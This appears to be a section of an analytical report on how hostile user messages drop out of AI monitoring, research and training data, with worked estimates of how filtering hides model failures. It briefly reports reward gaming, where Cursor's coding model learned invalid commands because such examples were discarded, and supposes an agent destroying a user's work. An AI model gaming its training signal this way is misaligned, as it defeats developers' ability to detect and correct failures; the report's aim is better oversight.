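Hostile messages can go missing in five ways. A company may block them before the model answers, the model may end the conversation, researchers may exclude them from their data, developers may remove them from training data, and users may opt out of having their conversations studied.

Anthropic can block or change its model's responses when it judges that a user's inputs break its rules, according to *Universal Usage Standards*, ConductAtlas' summary of the company's terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including people who use Claude through another company's product.

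Ordinary swearing at Claude is within the rules, so blocking should mostly affect messages that combine anger with something worse. For example, a developer whose agent has deleted a week's work might threaten to burn down the company's offices and, in the same message, name the command that did the damage. Refusing to answer may be sensible, but if the company's analysts see only messages that the model answered, they won't learn which command it was.

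Ending a conversation removes whatever the user would have written next. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The models may do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks them to. They must not do it if someone may be in imminent danger of harming themselves or others.

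After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it but can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message to continue from there. The thumbs and feedback buttons still work, so the user can report that Claude ended the conversation without good reason.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced in October, has since added a rule against abusive behaviour towards its models, effective 12 November. The rule bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). It applies to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and model testing remain allowed.

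Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation, and the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users (Sood, 2026, *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*). Claude can end conversations in its coding product as well as on its website (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*).

Anthropic developed the feature mainly out of concern for the welfare of its models, although it says it is highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. In tests, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company calls apparent distress, mostly when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after it refused. Goa reports that Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and Pope Leo XIV have rejected the premise that AI could be conscious.

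Whoever is right about that, the rule should remove little evidence about failures if Claude applies it as written. But Claude has to judge whether the abuse has a purpose. Someone who has been shouting about the same wrong answer for ten messages has one, but a model that still treats its answer as correct may not recognise it. According to Goa, Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders can't check how often this mistake happens.

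Ended conversations can also distort a count of hostility. A user who opens a new chat may begin it with an insult they could no longer send in the old one. That insult would look unprovoked unless the company checked whether Claude had just ended another conversation with the same user.

### Data left out of research and training

Researchers often remove difficult conversations before they start counting. Potts and Sudhof drew 261,792 English conversations from WildChat for their study of failures that users don't complain about. They excluded those WildChat had labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, which left 196,704. Most of these exclusions were attempts to get around the model's rules, requests for sexual content, or messages too ambiguous to categorise. They then removed another 28,141 conversations in which the model had refused immediately, leaving 168,563.

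These steps removed 36% of the original sample. They were not aimed at angry users, and the researchers had good reasons for them, since a refused request leaves little conversation to analyse. But the 18% failure rate describes only the conversations that remained. The rate for the original sample would be 11% if none of the removed conversations contained a failure, and 47% if all of them did.

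The exclusions could also affect the finding that 78% of failures were invisible. If a tenth of the 65,088 adversarial, explicit and unclassifiable conversations contained a failure that the user openly complained about, and the rest contained no failures, the number of visible failures would roughly double and the invisible share would fall to 64%. Nobody knows whether these users complained that often, but people who argue with a model about its rules are probably willing to complain about its failures.

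Developers also remove conversations from training data. Meta's researchers, for example, filtered rewritten answers, partly because some of the feedback consisted of harmful requests. No large developer appears to have described removing messages from training data because they were hostile.

Discarding abusive conversations could train a model toward failures that make people angrier. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, and training subtracts one point for each complaint, polite or abusive. After a mild failure, 30% of users complain politely and 10% abusively, so the average penalty is 0.4 points. After a serious failure, 10% complain politely and 50% abusively, so the average penalty is 0.6 points. If the developer discards every abusive conversation, the penalty falls to 0.3 points for the mild failure and 0.1 for the serious one, so training would favor the serious failure.

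Cursor's coding model exploited a similar gap when it learned to issue invalid commands, because the company was discarding those examples.

### Users who opt out

Opt-outs also remove data. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation and its study of worsening moods both left out people who had not allowed the use of their data. Unlike the other losses, this one is the user's choice, and a company that promised not to analyse somebody's conversations shouldn't look for a way around the promise.

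It is hard to say which way opt-outs bias the results. People who change their privacy settings may be more critical of technology, or they may discuss more sensitive subjects. If a quarter of the invented service's conversations came from people who opted out, and these people turned hostile twice as often as everyone else, the company would measure a hostility rate one fifth below the true one.

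A constant error of this kind wouldn't hide a spike. But if a scandal makes thousands of angry users opt out in the same week, measured hostility could fall just as real hostility rises. The company should track how many people opt out alongside the number of hostile conversations.

### What a filter costs the invented service

Suppose a filter drops 80% of the invented service's 690 daily hostile conversations before anyone analyses them. It removes 552 conversations, 160 of which (29%) contain a failure. The remaining 99,448 conversations contain 1,840 failures, so the measured failure rate falls from 2.00% to 1.85%.

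The filter barely changes the failure rate, but it removes most of the conversations in which failures are easiest to find. Only 1.8% of civil conversations contain a failure, so a reviewer would have to read about 8,800 of them to find another 160.

Much less is lost if the link between hostility and failure is weak. Suppose that there are still 690 hostile conversations a day, but hostility is only twice as common in conversations with a failure as in others. OpenAI found a similar factor for worsening moods and rule violations. The table compares the two cases.

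| | Hostility 20 times as common in failures | Hostility twice as common in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile conversations with a failure | 200 | 27 |
| Hostile conversations removed | 552 | 552 |
| Failures removed with them | 160 | 22 |
| Measured failure rate after filtering | 1.85% | 1.99% |
| Civil conversations to read to find as many failures | 8,800 | 1,100 |

The reviewer has to read twice as many conversations to replace the lost failures if the link is weak, and 16 times as many if it is strong. A company therefore needs to know how strong the link is before it can tell how much extra reading its filter causes, and it can't measure the link from filtered data.

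The filter also makes a spike harder to detect. With the strong link, 138 hostile conversations a day remain after filtering, with a standard deviation of about 12, so an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off at 35 extra hostile conversations. Each conversation that a new fault affects adds an average of 0.019 hostile conversations to the filtered count, compared with 0.095 without the filter. The fault must therefore affect about 1,850 conversations in a day to set off the alarm, compared with 830 without the filter.

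This calculation assumes that the filter removes hostile conversations at random. Real filters are more likely to remove the most abusive messages, so the company would be slowest to notice the faults that upset its users most. If a new fault makes people so angry that the filter drops 95% of their hostile conversations, the fault has to affect about 7,400 conversations before the alarm goes off.

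A filter can also make one kind of failure look much less common while changing the overall failure rate only slightly. Suppose that 100 of the service's 2,000 daily failures involve lost data, and that half of these make the user hostile. The filter removes 40 of the 100. The measured overall failure rate falls by less than a tenth, but lost data looks 40% less common than it is, so the company may decide to work on something else.

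In the filtered data, hostility occurs in 0.14% of conversations and accompanies only about 2% of failures. Analysts who don't know about the filter could reasonably but wrongly conclude that hostility is too rare to be worth monitoring.

### Deleting, tagging and counting

Most of the good reasons to filter hostile messages justify keeping them out of one place rather than deleting them everywhere. Malicious feedback can damage a model that trains on it, so developers should be able to exclude it from training, but it does much less harm in a monitoring log. If developers tag hostile conversations, the training team can leave them out and the monitoring team can still find them.

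A company that blocks a threatening message can still record the block, the reason for it, and what the model had done just before. If the number of blocked messages doubles after a release, the increase is worth investigating even if nobody reads the messages.

Reading abuse all day is unpleasant, and the company has a duty to the people it asks to do it. A language model could first remove the insults and keep the complaint, so that a reviewer sees only "the agent deleted the test folder". This might also make the review fairer, since AI judges can be swayed by another person's claim that the work was bad. The company should keep the original available, because the model may mistake part of the complaint for abuse, and a real threat may need a human decision.

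Privacy is the strongest argument for actually deleting angry messages. People may mention an employer, an illness or a divorce while explaining why a wrong answer mattered, and removing names doesn't always make such a story anonymous. Counting the messages is the least intrusive alternative to keeping them, and Claude Code's flag shows how little a count needs to record. But a count doesn't show what users were angry about, so a company that deletes the text at once has to wait for new complaints before it can start looking for the cause of a jump.

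A company can avoid most of this by separately reviewing a small random sample. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for very rare failures, sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose the invented service keeps a random tenth of the 552 hostile conversations it would otherwise drop each day and deletes the rest. Reviewers read the 55 or so it keeps and find about 16 failures, which the company multiplies by ten to estimate the total among all 552.

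The single-day estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 34 around the true figure of 160. Over 30 days, the total would be about 4,800, with a standard error under 200. The company would have deleted nine tenths of the conversations covered by the filter, but its reviewers would still have read about 480 failures in the users' own words.
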